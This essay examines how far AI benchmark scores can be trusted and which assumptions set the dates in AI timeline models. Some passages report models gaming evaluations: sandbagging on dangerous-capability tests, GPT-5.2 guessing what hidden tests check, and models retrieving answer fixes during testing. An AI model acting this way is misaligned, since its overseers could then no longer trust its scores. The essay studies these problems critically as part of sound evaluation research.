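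OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI competes on this test, so an outside check is useful. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. Without those tasks, its figures are about 23% and 25%.

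If roughly a quarter of the tasks can't be solved from their descriptions, a model working only from the descriptions can't score much above 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it probably passed some tasks another way.

### Contamination

A model has an unfair advantage on a test if it saw the questions or answers in training. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because its problems come from public code projects. AI companies train on public code, and these projects publish the original fixes along with release notes describing them.

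OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it shouldn't have seen. A separate model judged how much the tested model revealed, and in the worst cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away itself. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

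The check proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. Changing the test gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Astra scored 100% on a hacking test but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. This drop is an upper estimate of the effect of memory, since the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

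Models can also look up answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the fix from the project's history or the web (reported by the software vendor Hyrax, 2026). After Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points, so a drop of only 14 suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks anyway, or remembered them from training. The share of copied answers can therefore greatly exaggerate how much copying raises a model's score.

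### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another.

The standard software treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. The results also depended on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed.

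| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline figures are valid. The 99.9% figure is better for forecasting when a capability will exist, because that depends on what the model can do with the best available support. A trend line needs the standard figure, or at least the same set-up throughout. Otherwise a forecaster could mistake a change of software for several months of progress in AI.

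Differences like this also affect more ordinary tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results on FrontierMath may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used more powerful software or more computing power, or tested on a different set of problems. When the Center for AI Safety ran SWE-bench Pro for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it had to fix faults in the testing software. It also published its hardware set-up, because hardware can affect scores.

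### Which humans?

Whether AI has reached "human level" on a test depends on which people it is compared with. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that, five years ago, OpenAI gave a school mathematics test to a model, which scored 55%, and to children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%. The researchers also thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. The model was therefore five points short of human level if that means the children's score, but 45 points short if it means the perfect score expected of a bright pupil.

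ARC Prize chose its comparison group more systematically. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. Leaving out the people who failed makes the human standard somewhat harder to beat. But participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and someone with more practice would presumably need fewer moves. The result therefore shows that Astra plays more efficiently than a typical successful beginner, but not how it compares with an expert.

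### Developers as funders and reporters

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. In the version before the corrections, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest, so it could check whether OpenAI's models did better on the material the company had seen.

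Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a check of whether the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of them and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test is weak. Only 53 solutions were held back in the easier tiers, so the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 15 points either way, and an advantage of 20 points would be consistent with the data. OpenAI also had the questions for all the problems in those tiers, and the comparison can't correct for that.

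Developers also choose which results to publicise. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 and leaves out the 62.7%. Readers can easily look up the missing score in this case, because ARC Prize published both.

When a company announces that its AI has solved a famous open problem, there may be no record of the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody outside knows the success rate. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. A single solved problem shows that AI can sometimes do such work, but forecasters need the full list of problems it attempted to estimate how often it succeeds.

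### Models that recognise a test

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model might recognise a test for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, and deliberately do badly, which would make its score too low. They argue that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

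A model can also score higher because it recognises that it is being tested. While working on one SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It remembered a parameter from a later version of the software and decided to add it. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't explicitly ask for it. This case shows that a model's guess about how it will be graded can change its work, though a single case can't show how common this is.

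### Would anyone use the output?

Even if a test has no faults and the model has never seen the tasks, a passing score only means that the output passed an automatic check. That may not be enough for the people who have to use the output.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided all acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get 50%.

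After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards for code quality.

The gap doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old. On the other hand, the jobs were small, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines of code on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of 18 larger jobs, found that 38% of one model's attempts passed automatic tests but a smaller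 share was usable. Missing tests and poor documentation were among the problems, and these probably matter more on larger jobs.

The study gives weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference depends on which models METR includes. If the difference is real, forecasts based on test scores will predict usable work too early, and the error will grow over time.

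Records of real projects are hard to use as a check on test scores, because a change can be accepted without anyone else approving it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined proposed changes meant to make software run faster. In five projects, 41% of the changes proposed by AI agents were accepted into the software, compared with 80% of those proposed by people. In one of the five, most of the gap arose because people could approve their own work. Other people had approved only 17 of the 162 human changes, and the people who wrote them added 136 of the rest themselves. Reviewers had approved 72 of the agents' 169 changes, a much higher share. In another project, the gap did come from review, as reviewers approved 72% of human changes and 11% of the agents'.

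High acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted 73.5% of AI proposals to reorganise code, including many that introduced new quality problems. One reason may be a lack of close review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written proposals in its data received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest.

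People may also hold AI's work to a different standard. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For reorganised code, 146 were less willing if AI had written it, and only 21 were more willing. This could be prejudice or sensible caution based on experience. METR's reviewers didn't know who had written each fix, which is the main reason to trust its study over real acceptance rates as a measure of quality. But forecasters of AI's economic effects also need to know about distrust, because it slows adoption even when the work is good.

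Mathematicians have tried a similar exercise with proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how paid experts spent two days judging AI solutions to ten research problems, counting a proof as correct if it needed only minor revisions. The best system got six or seven right, with the seventh uncertain because of the graders' standard. Problems with a single numerical answer avoid this uncertainty because they don't require a proof.

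### Why the next model is hard to predict

A test shows the minimum a model can do, so a model that fails may still have the ability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart cite a published test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. If testers can miss this much ability in an existing model, their results are an even weaker guide to a model nobody has trained yet.

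FrontierMath tests this kind of extrapolation. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI ran it on the benchmark 32 times and reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the share of problems it solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. All available models together had solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that they would stay below 70% even with unlimited attempts. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 alone had scored 87% on the three easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

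The estimate may have been right about the models of its time, and Epoch AI claimed no more than that. Part of the later rise in scores came from correcting faulty problems. But a planner who had treated 70% as a limit on AI for the next few years would have been wrong within a year. Scores on Tier 4 rose even more, from below 10% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 early in 2026 to 88% for Fable 5 a few months later.

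Some safety plans depend on seeing a milder version of a dangerous ability before the dangerous version appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that both could appear in the same model, for example if one improvement in training produced both. How much warning tests provide therefore depends on their quality, how often companies run them, and how much more capable each new model is than the last.

### The case for pooling imperfect scores

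These faults would matter less if each test had different ones, because errors that are independent tend to cancel out in an average. If $k$ tests each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging 40 tests cuts the error by 84% if the tests' errors are uncorrelated, but by only 44% if those errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, adding more tests hardly helps.

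Wrong answer keys and badly written task descriptions cause errors that are mostly independent from test to test, so combining many tests largely averages them out. It doesn't remove errors that push many scores in the same direction. Most tests consist of the automatically checkable tasks that AI companies train on most heavily, so an index that combines dozens of them will still overstate how good AI is at other work. Tracking several indicators, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, works best if the indicators differ in kind, such as test scores and judgments by people who would have to use the output.

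Errors that stay constant also matter less for comparisons between models. An unsolvable task lowers every honestly earned score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which model is ahead. In METR's study, maintainers accepted many more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, and fixes from later Claude models had fewer serious faults. The automatic scores exaggerated how useful these models were but correctly showed that the models were improving.

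Pooling tests within a field keeps some of the detail that a general index loses. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first overall and in mathematics, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 points to 167. The software index is probably more relevant than the overall index to a forecast of how soon AI will automate its own development, which involves a lot of programming.

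## What do models of AI progress add, and which assumptions set their dates?

Forecasters can extend the trend in software scores to estimate when AI will automate its own development, which a high score alone doesn't show. The estimate assumes that whatever drives the trend keeps growing at the same rate. Models of AI progress represent the drivers separately, mainly computing power and research, so a forecaster can work out what happens if one slows down. These models need extra assumptions, one or two of which usually determine the date.

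### Effective compute

Nearly all of these models share a core. The compute in the largest training run is the money a company spends on it times the computation each dollar buys. Better methods then get more ability out of the same compute, so modellers multiply by algorithmic efficiency:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

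The forecaster assumes that AI of the target ability requires a certain amount of effective compute. The forecast date is when the largest training run reaches it. If compute grows by a factor $g_c$ each year and efficiency by a factor $g_a$, closing a gap of size $G$ takes

$$T = \frac{\log_{10} G}{\log_{10}(g_c \, g_a)} \text{ years}$$

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a millionfold gap closes in about five years. The table also shows how that time changes if the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way, or if growth measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) halves.

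| Gap to the requirement | 15-fold growth a year | Half as many orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| A millionfold | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| A billionfold | 7.7 years | 15.3 years |

When growth is this fast, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years, so modellers accept very rough estimates of the requirement. If growth is slower, the date is later and the same error moves it further.

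Rising costs are likely to slow growth in compute at some point. If compute for the largest run grows 5-fold a year, it increases 3,125-fold in five years. Even if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, spending on the largest run has to rise about 580-fold over that period, from $1 billion today to about $580 billion.

Estimates of the actual growth rates agree more closely on the total than on the split between compute and efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, uses Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold annual growth in compute and 3-fold in efficiency, for a total of 10.7-fold before rounding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 2.6-fold and 5-fold, for a total of 13-fold. The split matters if compute stops growing, because further progress would then depend on efficiency alone.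 Closing a millionfold gap would take nearly 13 years at Epoch AI's efficiency rate and under nine at METR's, assuming researchers could keep up the same pace without more compute for experiments.

Efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers compare how much compute different methods need to reach the same performance, and the result can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard for current methods. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do, now that companies use compute in several ways.

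### Biological Anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used biology to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI, which would have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She adjusted for algorithmic progress and worked out when someone would be able to pay for the training. Her median date was around 2050.

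Cotra took a weighted average of several anchors because the brain alone doesn't determine the training requirement. Some anchors assumed that AI has to learn tasks lasting seconds, others weeks or years. The most extreme anchor was all the computation that animals' brains did during evolution, more than 90% of it in nematode worms. The middle of the range was about twelve orders of magnitude more computation than was used to train GPT-3, the best language model of the time.

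Astral Codex Ten attributes the main error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic efficiency rather than the anchors, since the most plausible anchor alone gives almost the same date as the weighted average. Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow 1.3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 3-fold. She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing 1.7-fold a year. She chose a lower rate because she assumed progress would be slower for transformative AI, which researchers couldn't optimise for directly. She acknowledged spending less time on this number than on any other main input.

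By a rough calculation, if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 18 years at Cotra's rate of efficiency improvement and 12 at Epoch AI's. If compute only doubles each year, it takes 29 years at Cotra's rate and 15 at Epoch AI's. An error in one growth rate therefore shifts the forecast date more when the other rate is slow.

This account may be too simple. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that she did so through about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. A model that can reach an earlier date in that many ways leaves its user a lot of freedom in choosing the inputs.

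*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Its author accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of between four and five. But this works only if every guess is roughly right, and including worm brains in the average suggests that the method could produce guesses unrelated to the answer. This is a fair reason to distrust the requirement, but nobody can show that it was wrong until transformative AI exists.

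Holden Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the report, treating its extreme anchors as limits, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If developers could run as much computation as evolution used, they could presumably find general intelligence by searching for it, as evolution did. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions even this upper limit. It could be too low, because nobody knows how to describe a set of possible AI designs that contains a general intelligence and is also small enough to search efficiently.

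Cotra's report gave too narrow a range of dates. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecasts. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, had noticed that Cotra entered efficiency and the price of compute as single values. The final distribution therefore left out uncertainty about them.

### Adding AI that does research

In Cotra's model, the pace of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI can speed up AI research. He split this research into many tasks and assumed a size for the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of them and AI that can automate them all. His other inputs were much like Cotra's.

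A simple version of the feedback, which METR also uses, is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R \, S^{1-\beta}$$

where $S$ is algorithmic efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is zero, constant effort produces exponential growth. If $\beta$ is 0.5, efficiency can grow 5-fold a year only if research effort grows about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five). AI that does research adds to $R$, so a rise in $S$ can pay for the next one.

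Astral Codex Ten says that this feedback moved the median from Cotra's 2053 to 2043, though AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Davidson's date as 2040. Replacing Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's data moved the date further than the feedback had. John Crox reran the model in 2025 and got 2030, while the AI Futures Project puts the updated medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. As with Cotra's report, faster growth in effective compute accounts for most of the shift. GATE, a similar Epoch AI model that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

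### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* uses METR's time horizon, instead of the brain, as its benchmark. It forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which could do all the coding that the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two models, each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that such a system would need. One chose ten years of human work and another chose six weeks. They then extended METR's trend to that length and moved the date earlier to allow for AI's help with research.

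They gave 40–45% of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, shows what follows from this choice. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

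$$T_0 + (1-\alpha)T_0 + (1-\alpha)^2 T_0 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}$$

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon or the required horizon, so AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would still reach any requirement, even a trillion years, by the same date. The horizon would take 90 months to become infinite with an $\alpha$ of 0.05, and 30 months with an $\alpha$ of 0.15. The forecasters had fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 without explaining why or allowing for uncertainty.

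METR's data couldn't settle which curve to use. When titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the 11 points then available, both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique also pointed out mistakes in the code. One made the model estimate that AI research was running about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3–30%.

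The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepted several of these points. Correcting the mistake about research speed made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group argues that 30% is still high enough to plan for, and that the alternative to using a flawed model is relying on intuition alone.

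The group did not concede on the shape of the curve, and now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The group also expects that moving from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 would take fewer new skills than moving from one minute to two.

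If such an AI is possible, the first argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards. It doesn't show that the bend has started, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. A horizon that doubled at a steady rate until 2040 and then shot up would fit the argument just as well. titotal's objection therefore still holds for the date, because a forecast of 2027 or 2029 depends on when the curve bends.

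The critique isn't much evidence against early dates in general. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by publication, but the team still saw 2027 as about the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median if the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

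### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, covers three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI researchers improve AI without human help. The main inputs are the company's compute and staff, the time-horizon trend, and guesses about how much each kind of automation speeds up research. The main output is the date of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

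With Lifland's settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the old model did. Very little of the delay came from new information about AI. Fixing two errors in the old model, which left out diminishing returns to research and exaggerated how much early AI helps, added about two years. Accounting for the compute that experiments need added another year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added one year, and so did new parameter estimates, some of which reflected recent data.

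AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

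On a plain exponential, going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, so shortening each doubling by six weeks brings the date forward by 16 months. Lowering the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. Each change may be justified, but they aren't separate pieces of evidence, because Opus 4.6 influenced both, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement.

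The assumed shape of the curve still affects the forecast date more than anything else. METR found that changing one parameter, which sets whether doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December settings, a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034, but a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

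By August 2026 the group had acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the curve and that no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder. It therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group prefers the other, which uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

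A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, so the gain over working without AI is 1. He expects that gain to double every five months and an Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20, a gain of 19. This takes

$$\log_2 19 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to May 2028. If current uplift is really 1.04, about the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported on average, it moves to autumn 2027. The date now depends on something that researchers can measure, which is a real improvement, even if they haven't measured it well.

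Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It's a weak reason, since he chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that its existing views may have influenced its choices, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his inputs for it.

Overall, the August update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. The group's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model but lowered it to 60% because the model seemed to understate the uncertainty. The group says its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would need to add the delay.

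### A smaller model with a similar answer

METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model that has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for AI that automates 99% of AI research is 2032, even though Kwa left out some of the effects that produce the fastest scenarios, such as superhuman research taste.

In Kwa's model, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating a share $f$ of the work multiplies the labour on each remaining task by $1/(1-f)$, or a hundredfold at 99% automation. But research also needs compute for experiments, so output grows much less. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, which is within Kwa's range, the hundredfold increase raises output only 2.5-fold ($100^{0.2}$). Growth in compute adds more to output than automation does.

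The date depends mostly on guesses about how quickly ideas get harder to find ($\beta$) and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa assumes that automation follows an S-shaped curve, and that going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and about 240 million times as much. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, so the date shifts by almost five years depending on the compute guess alone.

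Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. His model is good evidence that forecasts of the early 2030s don't depend on the superexponential curve, but weaker evidence that those forecasts are right, because he took the model's structure from the AI Futures Model and many of its values from other forecasters' guesses.

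Sarma and colleagues complain that nobody independent has validated the influential compute-based models. Even an independent reviewer would struggle to test how a model treats the feedback between AI and research. The usual test is to run the model on old data and compare its output with what happened next, but Kwa notes that AI automated very little research before 2025, so there is hardly any relevant data to test against.

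### Starting from ignorance

Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AGI while using as little information about AI as possible. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he treated each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt that might have succeeded. If the first attempt had a chance of $1/k$ and the first $n$ attempts failed, the chance of success within the next $m$ is

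$$\frac{m}{k - 1 + n + m}$$

The estimate depends on the starting year, the chance of success on the first attempt, and what counts as an attempt. Davidson compared AI with other ambitious research goals and used about 1 in 300 for the first attempt. If each of the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 counts as a failed attempt, the chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2040 is about 4%. That chance rises to 8% if the first attempt is given a 1 in 100 chance of success, and falls to about 1% if it is given 1 in 1,000.

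The definition of an attempt can matter even more. If an attempt is a given increase in compute or in the number of researchers, the 2020s contain far more attempts than the 1970s did. Davidson weighed several definitions and reached a central estimate of about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson's method provides a starting point for the other models rather than a rival to them. To get from 4% to an even chance of AGI by 2040, a forecaster needs evidence about 26 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Current AI systems may well provide that evidence. But a forecast for the 2030s then depends heavily on interpreting those systems as progress towards AGI, and Davidson's method deliberately doesn't assess whether they are.

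### Will scaling present methods be enough?

Models that convert compute into a date assume that present methods can produce AGI with some finite amount of compute. If present methods can't do so at any scale, AGI depends on a discovery that growth rates can't predict. Readers can adjust for this by multiplying a model's probability by the chance that present methods suffice. For example, Halstead's unadjusted model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If there is a 60% chance that present methods suffice for one, and the model is right if they do, the chance becomes 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, plus the chance that a discovery makes one possible by then.

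The case for scaling begins with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as it grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one in 2022:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows a tenfold increase in both, which roughly halves the second and third terms. The first term is the error that scaling cannot remove.

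Sarma and colleagues count this regularity as genuine predictive evidence, and Astral Codex Ten says that the scaling laws have mostly held. But the laws predict how well a model predicts text, and forecasters still have to link that to the ability to do a job. Supporters of scaling base the link on experience. Kokotajlo, for example, says that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another over the last ten years.

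Data is the most concrete obstacle. When $D$ stops growing, the third term stops shrinking, however large the model becomes. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock of human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. AI companies have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for correct results. This creates new training data, but it works best where a program can check the answer.

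Reinforcement learning may also have given progress a temporary boost. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without a much larger budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected a slowdown for this reason. Lifland moves his dates later partly because the group's model has no separate limit on data.

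Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models lack a model of the physical world. People and animals build one mainly by watching and acting, and he argues that text contains too little information about that world. He has also argued that a system that produces one token at a time will go astray on long tasks because its errors accumulate. If each step has a chance $e$ of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of completing $n$ steps without one is $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

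Results from 2025 and 2026 count against the argument about errors. If the risk of a fatal mistake is constant for each minute of human work, GPT-4's four-minute time horizon implies a 16% risk per minute, and Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon implies 0.1%. So systems that write one token at a time don't have a fixed error rate. LeCun's formula also doesn't fit the remaining failures well. With a constant risk, Opus 4.6 should have an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate is about 70 minutes. The model seems to fail some tasks for reasons other than their length.

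LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. In METR's 2025 comparison of different kinds of work, time horizons were far shorter on computer tasks that require looking at a screen. Most of the striking results since then have been in mathematics, programming and games, which provide little evidence about how AI handles physical work. But an AI may not need to understand the physical world to automate AI research, so LeCun and the AI Futures Project could both be right, he about human-level intelligence and it about the Automated Coder.

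The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well near their training data but fail unpredictably further away, and that reliable AI will also need explicit symbols and rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with standard software, which is hard to explain as recall of training data. But it did much worse on a hacking test without historical vulnerabilities, as Marcus would expect, though the new flaws may have been harder. It also solved hardly any of the open Erdős problems. Models have become much better at unfamiliar problems, but they are still unreliable on them.

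The dispute is partly about what "scaling" includes. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason and letting them think longer before answering. This progress didn't require a new kind of network, but it involved more than scaling up earlier training methods. Marcus can also point out that the best systems now use some of the symbols and rules he asked for, since they write and run programs and check proofs with formal software.

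The past two years provide little support for the narrow claim that larger networks and more text are enough. The broad claim, that today's networks will be enough with whatever improvements companies find, fits the evidence well so far, but it is difficult to refute because any new method that works can count as a success for it.

Some people on each side have said what would change their forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI later if AI revenue only doubled in 2026 and sooner if it quadrupled. Kwa writes that his forecast would be too early if growth in compute and research staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and companies ran out of new ways to turn spending into better performance.

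Scaling would look insufficient if compute kept growing about threefold a year for two or three years while AI got no better at work that people have to judge, such as designing a useful experiment. METR's test of whether models can design useful AI evaluations is an early measure of such work, and no model had passed it by November 2026. Slow progress after a fall in spending wouldn't show that scaling is insufficient, since it could just mean that companies had stopped scaling.

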